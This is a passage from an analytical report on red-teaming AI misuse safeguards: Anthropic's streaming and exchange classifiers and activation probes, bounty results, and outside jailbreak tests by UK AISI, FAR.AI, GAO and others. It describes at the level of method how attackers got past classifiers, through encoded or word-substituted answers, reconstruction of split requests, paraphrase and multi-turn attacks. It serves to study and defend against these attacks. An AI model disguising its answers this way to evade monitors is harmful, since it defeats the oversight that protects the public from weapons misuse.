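A provider can settle part of this disagreement by measuring the effect of account bans separately. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes letting testers keep their accounts but telling them each time they would have lost one. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, and the developer adds that time for every ban. If testers find a working attack after ten hours and six such bans, and each new account takes two hours to open, the attack would take 22 hours. An attacker who already has enough spare accounts would need only ten.

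## Red-teaming of production classifiers

Few of the tests so far looked separately at disguised answers, and most used small models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has come closest to a direct test. In two studies, it paid people to attack streaming classifiers it was building for its own service. The attackers had weeks to adapt their methods, and some got the model to disguise its answers.

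### One classifier for the prompt and one for the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a guard against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. The guard was designed mainly to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful requests in a domain. A person without expertise would need detailed answers to many questions to make a CBRN weapon and couldn't tell which answers were wrong, so a reliable strategy would be far more useful to them than a few lucky successes.

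The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model that Anthropic had trained to help without refusing wrote requests to match the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team then added disguised examples by translating and paraphrasing these, rewriting some in the style of known jailbreaks, and having a language model invent new attacks, some over several turns.

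The output classifier did not read the prompt, so it could miss an answer that made sense only to someone who had read it. To cover this gap, the team trained the input classifier to block prompts in which the user tried to set up a code with the model.

At every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer is harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. In training, each partial answer carries the label of the finished one. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

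loss = λ × (loss for predicting the next token) + sum over all tokens t of E(y, pₜ)

pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁ … sₜ)

Here y is the label, sₜ is the classifier's score at token t, and E is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y. The next-token term, weighted by λ, regularizes training. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, which shifts pₜ from the current token's score to the highest score so far. If the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the third pₜ is 0.3 when ω = 0 and 0.8 when ω = 1. Using the highest score so far matches how the guard works in use, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer. But it makes early training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token gets corrected, so the team phased it in.

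### Thousands of hours against the prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. Participants knew the system's design, and each tried to get answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on all ten. The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400 hours.

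A language model graded the answers against lists of key facts taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and nobody succeeded on more than six even when all their reports were combined.

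The strongest reports relied mainly on paraphrasing the request in harmless terms and getting very long answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that these strategies exploited the grading more than the guard, because a long answer can earn points for general technical detail that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. They also admit that the grader had trouble distinguishing background knowledge from usable instructions, so some of the paraphrases may have been real partial bypasses.

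The prototype that achieved this result would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A guard that strict will block many attacks along with many ordinary users' harmless requests.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error outside the output classifier. The error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer. Anderson's requirement that a system always invoke its monitor covers this kind of failure.

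The team also replayed a random 10% of the attackers' queries against different combinations of safeguards. Claude with its usual safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. The 14% is low for a model without classifiers, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to avoid the classifiers.

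### A cheaper version and a public test

To make a version it could deploy, the team built both classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and added many more examples of harmless content. The classifiers cut the success rate of thousands of synthetic attacks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. Before grading, a language model turned encoded answers back into plain English, so an attack could count as a success even if its answer was encoded. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

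The team also checked how much a user could read before the guard stopped an answer. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attacks, but in 117 of the blocked cases, the text the user would already have seen was harmful. Counting these as failures raises the number of attacks that may have succeeded from 330 to 447.

Output classifiers did better against attacks with unfamiliar disguises than against those with familiar ones. One explanation the team offers is that unfamiliar disguises often made the model write worse, so its answers looked more suspicious. If so, part of the classifiers' success depends on the model handling the disguise badly, and that advantage could shrink as models improve.

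In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the most successful strategies included encoding the answer and replacing revealing words with harmless ones. This is direct evidence that disguised harm can get past a streaming classifier that reads only the answer.

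The conditions favored the attackers in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could retrain them and investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

### How much do partial jailbreaks matter?

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the first red-teaming program. Willison thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the ten questions would still reveal a worrying gap. On this view, the absence of a universal jailbreak is not enough to call a guard successful.

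Sharma and colleagues defend the emphasis on universal jailbreaks with a simple model of a project that needs N successful steps. They assume that a person with full answers completes each step 95% of the time. For the guarded model they use their best attacker's results, which give full detail 60% of the time and half the detail 40% of the time. With half the detail, the chance of completing a step is 50%, so the average is:

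0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Because losses compound across steps, a 50-step project has about an 8% chance of success (0.95⁵⁰) with full answers and about a two-in-a-million chance (0.77⁵⁰) with the guard.

The benefit is much smaller for a three-step project, where the chance of success falls only from 86% to 46%. In the model, a failed step also ends the project, but the team acknowledges that people could often recover by asking again. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for a skilled person who needs only a few missing pieces. The seriousness of a partial jailbreak is still a matter of judgment. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that AI developers and governments had no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity.

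### Disguises that an output classifier can't interpret

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reports two classes of attack, found in further testing, that could get past separate input and output classifiers. Reconstruction attacks spread harmful information across harmless-looking segments of a longer text and have the model put it back together. Output obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only to someone who has the prompt. An attacker can combine the two, using reconstruction to get the request past the input classifier and obfuscation to get the answer past the output classifier.

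Glukhov and colleagues' theorem describes this weakness in filters that read only the output, and more training on answers alone can't supply the missing context. The output layer that Bayoumi and colleagues tested also reread the answer without the conversation, so it would have the same weakness. Other obfuscated answers, such as those in a common encoding, can be understood without the prompt, so a better output classifier could in principle catch them.

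### What disguise costs the model

Like the jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tested, disguise makes the model less capable. The team gave Claude Opus 4 the questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and asked it to reason before choosing an answer. It got 74.2% right under normal conditions, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model therefore kept 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and 49% under the second.

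The gap between the two attacks matters more than the average loss because it shows how heavily the loss depends on the disguise. An attacker can look for a disguise that harms the answers less, so operators cannot assume that disguised output will be of little use to its recipient. The team expected attackers to find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

Two attacks on one model can't show how small the loss in performance could become. Neither attack used a disguise that can be interpreted only with the prompt, which is the kind an output classifier is least able to detect. Replacing a few revealing words might reduce the model's performance much less than writing in a cipher, though the study didn't measure this. A multiple-choice test measures whether the model can still reason under the attack, but not whether a person could decode and follow a long set of instructions.

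### Reading the answer together with the prompt

The team's remedy was an exchange classifier, a streaming classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It works in two steps:

1. It scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would.
2. While the model writes, it scores the answer in small batches of tokens, each time with the whole conversation as context.

Caching lets the classifier reuse its work on the prompt instead of processing it again for every batch. The team expected this design to help against both classes of attack. A fragmented request often becomes recognizable once the model starts putting it together in the answer, and a substituted word is easier to recognize if the classifier has read the prompt that introduced it.

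The team compared this with a new version of the older design, which had separate input and output classifiers. It set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Red-teamers then tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. The team counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

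Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the system with separate classifiers over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. Four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions, and the attackers estimated that these took 27 hours on average to find. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also got answers to all eight, and took 100 hours to find.

These results don't isolate the benefit of reading the prompt. The exchange classifier judged answers with Claude Haiku 3.5, while the older design used a smaller model. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers resist attacks better. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, but the team doubted that this had much effect, because the earlier study had found that resistance depended mostly on the classifiers.

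### Saving the expensive check for suspicious exchanges

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers. To reduce this, the team built a cascade in which a small exchange classifier checks everything and a larger one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, checks only what the small one flags. Because a flag from the small classifier doesn't block the answer, the team could make that classifier very sensitive without refusing many harmless requests.

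The savings are easy to estimate. The small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one and flags about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs about:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that. Newer models and more efficient software reduced compute further, so the original exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole new system. However, the large classifier never checks an attack that the small one misses, so a disguise only needs to get past the weaker classifier.

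Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five attacks got detailed answers to all eight questions. The abstract of the conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents this result as evidence of protection against universal jailbreaks. But according to a footnote in the fuller version, expert red-teamers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore doesn't show that no universal jailbreak existed.

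### Probes on the model's activations

The team reduced the cost further by using calculations that the guarded model already performs. The results of these calculations are the model's activations, also called hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A score of z = 0 means a probability of 50%. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the team estimated that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

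The probe was trained on the same kind of exchanges as the other classifiers. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 labeled each exchange as a whole. Two changes to the probe's training helped it work during streaming.

The first was smoothing, in which the team averaged the scores over a window of 16 tokens before converting them into a probability. Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8. Without smoothing, the high score gives a probability of harm above 99.9% and could end a harmless answer. With smoothing, the average score is −1.375, which gives a probability of about 20%. In use, the software keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

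The team also changed how much each token counts in the loss. A harmful exchange often starts with the same words as a harmless one. If training gave every token equal weight, the probe would learn to assign the shared opening a probability of about 50%, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet. The new loss weights each token according to its smoothed score, z̄:

loss = sum over t of vₜ × E(y, pₜ)

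vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / (sum of exp(z̄ / τ) over all tokens)

Here pₜ is the probability from the smoothed score, and τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. If the smoothed scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −3 and 3, the last point gets 99.5% of the weight, so training hardly penalizes the probe for rating the first two harmless. If the exchange were harmless instead, the same weighting would heavily penalize the false alarm at the last point, which suits a streaming guard.

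On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did better than the small classifier in the cascade and almost as well as the large one. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. Reading all the model's layers worked better than reading a few. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The true attack success rate may be higher than reported, because the team counted an attack as blocked if the guard flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared.

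Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's worked better than using either alone. Their scores on the attacks were less closely correlated than those of the two external classifiers, so one could more often catch what the other missed. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. The test on old attacks doesn't show whether this is true, because an attacker might disguise attacks differently to get past a probe.

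### The final system

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too, and the software combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, so a strong safe rating from the classifier can outweigh a weak harmful rating from the probe.

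During a month of tests on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic estimates the added computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't report whether the experts who had broken the cascade also tried this system.

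### Do the counts show an improvement?

The table gives the published counts for the four systems, with exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated for this report. The intervals assume that each query has the same small, independent chance of revealing a vulnerability.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) |
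|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but the intervals overlap widely, so the ranking is uncertain from these counts alone. If the final system and the separate classifiers had the same true rate, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the final system about 15% of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger when we combine the three systems that read the prompt and answer together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If their true rate were the same as the separate classifiers', chance would produce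 a difference at least this large in their favor about 4% of the time.

These figures understate the uncertainty. In the last campaign, people made about 114 attempts an hour, and these weren't independent trials because many were probably small variations on one idea.

The campaigns also differed in ways that could have raised or lowered the rates. Before testing the cascade, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants examples of questions and grading lists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped attackers, so the later systems may be better than their counts suggest. However, the team also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions and stopped counting queries against a budget. People may have reported fewer partial successes or sent more queries for each discovery, either of which would make the later systems look better.

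The savings in compute are much clearer than the gain in robustness. The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system, whose 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals was measured on only 5,000 conversations. Compared with the newer version of the separate classifiers, the drop is about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

Anthropic built the guards, chose the questions, paid the attackers and graded the answers, so it had an interest in a good result. But it published the vulnerabilities and the experts' success, which makes the study more credible. Government and third-party testers have also examined some of its systems.

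The study covers only CBRN weapons, and its results may not carry over to other domains. Ordinary users rarely ask how to make these weapons, so a strict guard interrupts few people. In computer security, attackers and defenders often need the same information, so a guard with the same detection rate might block far more legitimate work.

Results from human bounty programs may also understate what attackers can now do. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons on its production classifiers for biological weapons. People worked most of the hours counted in the two studies, so the totals are a poor guide to how long an attacker with similar tools would need.

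### Harmless science and unchecked traffic

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all traffic, and the refusals fall mainly on people who work near the forbidden subjects, such as biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced biology blocks on that newer model by about 85% to curb false positives, but continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The red-teaming counts for earlier models don't show how well the looser settings resist disguised answers.

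A classifier also can't stop traffic that it never checks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap in which the biological classifiers did not run on exchanges with contractors. A more accurate classifier would not have fixed this failure of complete mediation. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone misused the model.

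Anthropic has since added a check that runs after the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation it has just had and report whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

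That rate is 20 times the final system's refusal rate, but a mistaken flag for review inconveniences the user much less than a blocked answer. The check might help detect disguised answers, because the model that wrote a coded answer may also be able to interpret it. But a prompt that misled the model while it was answering could also mislead its assessment. Even a correct assessment comes too late to keep the answer from the user, though it can help the operator find the account and identify the disguise.

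## Outside tests of released models

Tests by outsiders are a useful check on Anthropic's own red-teaming, in which the company chose the questions and graded the answers. They also cover other companies' models. Most outside testers attack the complete service a customer would use, so they measure the combined effect of all its safeguards.

### Expert effort in the UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that they had found one for every system whose safeguards they had tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

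The effort required had risen sharply, at least for biological misuse. On one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The increase came after several companies added new safeguards, including Anthropic's streaming classifiers. But the institute didn't name the two systems, which may come from different developers, so the gap could partly reflect differences between companies.

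Progress elsewhere was much slower. The testers often found jailbreaks far more easily outside biology, and open-weight models remained quick to break. More capable models weren't reliably safer, as capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute also says a capable model may be easier to attack if it can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. This is how disguised harm would get past a streaming classifier. The institute raises this as a possibility and gives no success rate.

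In February 2026, the institute reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours experts need to break a system may therefore become a less useful measure of its security.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates security in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked seven models through their developers' APIs, the paid interfaces that customers' software uses. They tested four in the week of June 29, 2026, and three newer ones in the week of July 13.

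They started with 67 fixed techniques, mostly adapted from research papers and public forums. These included fictional framing, encoding, translation and scripted follow-up messages. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. For each model and subject, an attack had to pass three rounds:

1. It worked on at least 4 of 8 harmful goals.
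2. It worked on at least half of 24 different goals.
3. It worked on at least 75% of all 72 goals in the subject.

The 360 goals covered five subjects: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Automatic judges checked whether each answer complied, addressed the goal and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. An attack that passed all three checks counted as a universal jailbreak.

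The table gives the results for the newest model tested from each developer. Except for the two lower bounds, the cost is the amount spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
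| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

Experience made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. Both kinds of attack did best on the same subjects, which suggests that the expert exploited known weak points more effectively instead of finding new ones.

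The low prices also matter for users of the stronger models, because an attacker blocked by a guard on one service, such as Claude, can seek the same information from another, such as Grok.

### How the cost estimate works

The simple average has a flaw. Ten successful attacks may be minor variations on one idea, and an attacker needs only one that works. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

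cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × (N / W) × redundancy

N is the number of candidates. W is the sum of each candidate's chance of passing both a quick screen and a full test, so N / W is the average number of candidates the attacker must try. The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful attacks are all different, and rises as they share more techniques.

The screen takes 8 attempts. A candidate that passes gets 95 more. The total of 103 is enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an attack at the lower rate and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting one at the higher rate.

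Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are certain to pass both tests and the rest are certain to fail the screen. The attacker then tries 20 candidates on average and makes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts on each. At an invented price of $0.50 per attempt, the search costs about $128. If the redundancy factor is 2, the cost doubles to $255.

By this method, the known costs of breaking Grok ranged from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks, and those for Gemini ranged from $307 to $581. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in either model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, uses the simple average instead and gives Grok's cost for cyberattacks as $24. The dollar amounts therefore depend heavily on the method, but the models ranked the same in every variation the team tried.

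### Why a lower bound is not a proof

If no candidate succeeds, W is close to zero and the formula gives an enormous cost. The team then sets W to about 3, based on the standard statistical rule that if none of N random trials succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at most about 3/N. For 1,000 random attacks, that is 0.3%, and the resulting bound on the cost is $14,200.

The bound is the same for every subject on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't show which of these is best defended. It mainly reflects the size of the search, and a longer search without a success would have raised it.

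The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. At a rate of 0.3%, about 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks even though the sample contained none. An attacker who tried 33 combinations at random would then have about a 9% chance of finding at least one.

The bound doesn't apply to other search methods. The team excluded adaptive methods because of their cost, though it acknowledges they can be especially effective against the most robust models.

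A human check of 600 answers found that the automatic judges had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If they missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75%, so some attacks that met the team's definition may not have been counted. This probably had little effect on the results for Anthropic and OpenAI, because the human review found no real successes among 200 attempts on two of their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

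In other ways, the estimate understates the cost of attacks, because it assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and leaves out the attacker's time and the cost of replacing closed accounts. It is most useful for comparing models tested in the same way.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

A model without a known universal jailbreak can still give many harmful answers. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security firm 0DIN worked on Claude Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN counted 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Opus 4.8 either. Both results can be true because a jailbreak can work on some requests without reaching 75% in any of the five subjects.

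*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), looked at what a person could get from one sustained attempt. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. All four produced workable plans for attacks, two involving explosives and two aimed at the electrical grid, in less than 12 hours each. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The services had assembled existing information within hours instead of weeks or months.

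In every case, the services' safeguards detected part of the attack and refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the testers got around these measures with common techniques.

Multi-turn conversations also remain a problem. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns. They succeeded up to 88% of the time, and no model resisted completely.

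Newer models are harder to break in a single attempt. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that organizes public red-teaming contests, covers 54 models on chemical and biological misuse. Its attacks include single messages and longer conversations. The chance that one attempt would break GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%.

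Ten independent attempts with a 2.9% success rate would have about a 25% chance of at least one success, though real attempts at the same goal aren't independent. In Gray Swan's November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 of those people succeeded, averaging about 133 successes each. A small group of skilled or persistent people may therefore account for most of the successes against a guard.

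### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to restrict a released model. Amazon researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to identify a few known software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to the security company F5 (2026). On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5.

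The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic complied but objected that the jailbreak was narrow. It argued that every deployed model has such weaknesses, and that one of them shouldn't force the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. The 0DIN count partly supports this argument, since Fable 5 had far fewer working jailbreaks than its predecessors. But a narrow jailbreak can be serious if what it reveals is dangerous enough. Here the vulnerabilities were already known, which limited the harm from identifying them.

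The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and access returned the next day with a new safeguard. F5's *Adversarial tales* describes it as a classifier that screens for prompts seeking vulnerabilities or code to exploit them, and sends them to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of tests, but acknowledged that it also flagged some legitimate programming requests.

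The 99% figure is for a known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new disguise. The classifier also acts on prompts, which makes the remedy an input check, not a decoding-time guard. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after access returned, presumably with the classifier in place. Its failure to find a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks therefore doesn't show how the model would have performed in early June.

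The case also affected OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI was working with the government on "a repeatable process for future model releases."

A severity scale for jailbreaks, proposed in November 2026, could make disputes like the one between Anthropic and the government easier to settle. A success rate alone is a poor basis for settling them, because an attack that extracts known software flaws from one model could have the same success rate as an attack that extracts weapons instructions from several.

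### Which layer stopped the attack?

A tester who sees only a refusal can't tell whether it came from the prompt check, the model itself, or a monitor on the model's reasoning or answer. A successful attack shows that every active layer failed, but not whether the guard missed a disguised answer or harm stated in plain words.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduces a safety index that combines five sets of tests. One set tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. The testers used closed models through their developers' own services but ran open-weight models themselves, without safety classifiers. A closed model may therefore score higher than an open one because of its filters, even if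 the underlying models are equally cautious.

The index also distinguishes refusals by the provider's API from refusals by the model. This comes closer to isolating the guard, but the split can mislead because a request blocked by the API never reaches the model. Suppose the API's filter blocks 80 of 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 18 of the rest and gives harmful answers to two. Without the filter, the model might have refused 79 of the blocked requests or only 12. The number of harmful answers would then rise to 3 or to 70, although the recorded split is the same in both cases.

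Timm and colleagues measured a similar split for requests without a jailbreak. The table shows the share of these requests that each API blocked before the model generated anything, averaged over their two equal sets of goals. For Gemini and Grok, it also shows the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

| Subject | Claude Fable 5: blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked / cost | Grok 4.5: blocked / cost |
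|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% / $307 | 39% / $102 |
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% / none found | 82% / none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% / $393 | 6% / $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% / $316 | 0% / $164 |
| Cyberattacks | 100% | 88% | 0% / $581 | 0% / $206 |

Biology was the most heavily filtered subject on Gemini and Grok, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak. This suggests that a strong outer filter helps. But the judges missed a third of the successful biology answers in the human check, which made universal jailbreaks harder to detect. Partial filtering seems to have helped less. Grok's API blocked 39% of the plain chemical requests, yet chemical weapons took the least effort to break.

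Testers found no universal jailbreak for chemical weapons in GPT-5.6 Sol either, although its API blocked only 1% of the plain requests. The protection may have come from the model's training or from a check on its reasoning or answer. The prompt filter may also react more strongly to jailbreaks than to plain requests. The API blocked every plain request to Fable 5, so these figures don't show how the model itself would have responded.

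All of these blocks came before the model wrote its first token, so they reflect a prompt filter, not a decoding-time guard. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's reasoning because it may reveal harm even when the visible answer is encoded or translated. They consider text filters useful but often vulnerable to disguise and indirect wording. They also cite 2026 research in which the loss of quality from jailbreaks disappeared as models became more capable.

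### Switching off one layer at a time

A more reliable way to measure a safeguard layer is to turn it off and repeat the test. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, describes this kind of setup in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on October 26, about three weeks before the release. OpenAI supplied three versions of the same underlying model: one with full safeguards, one without the system's biological classifiers, and one with no biological safeguards.

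Every version with full safeguards refused requests for help with evading biological screening throughout the assessment. An early version rarely refused them without the classifiers, so the classifiers must have been responsible for most of the refusals in the complete system. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test even without the classifiers.

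A test of the complete service would have missed this weakness because the early version looked safe from outside. But the model would rarely have refused a disguised request that got past the classifiers. Fixing the model added a second layer of protection against such requests.

The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of a decoding-time guard, because "system-level classifiers" can include checks on the prompt as well as the answer. If the developer turned off only the output classifier, testers could send the same disguised requests to the system with and without it and compare how much usable harmful content got through. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation for this test because they can't turn off the classifier through an ordinary account.

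Results like these can also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts that range from harmless to extremely dangerous. Most models' scores stayed about the same between October 6 and November 5, 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Developers can change a model's safeguards after release, so an operator or regulator who relies on a launch test may be relying on settings that have since changed.
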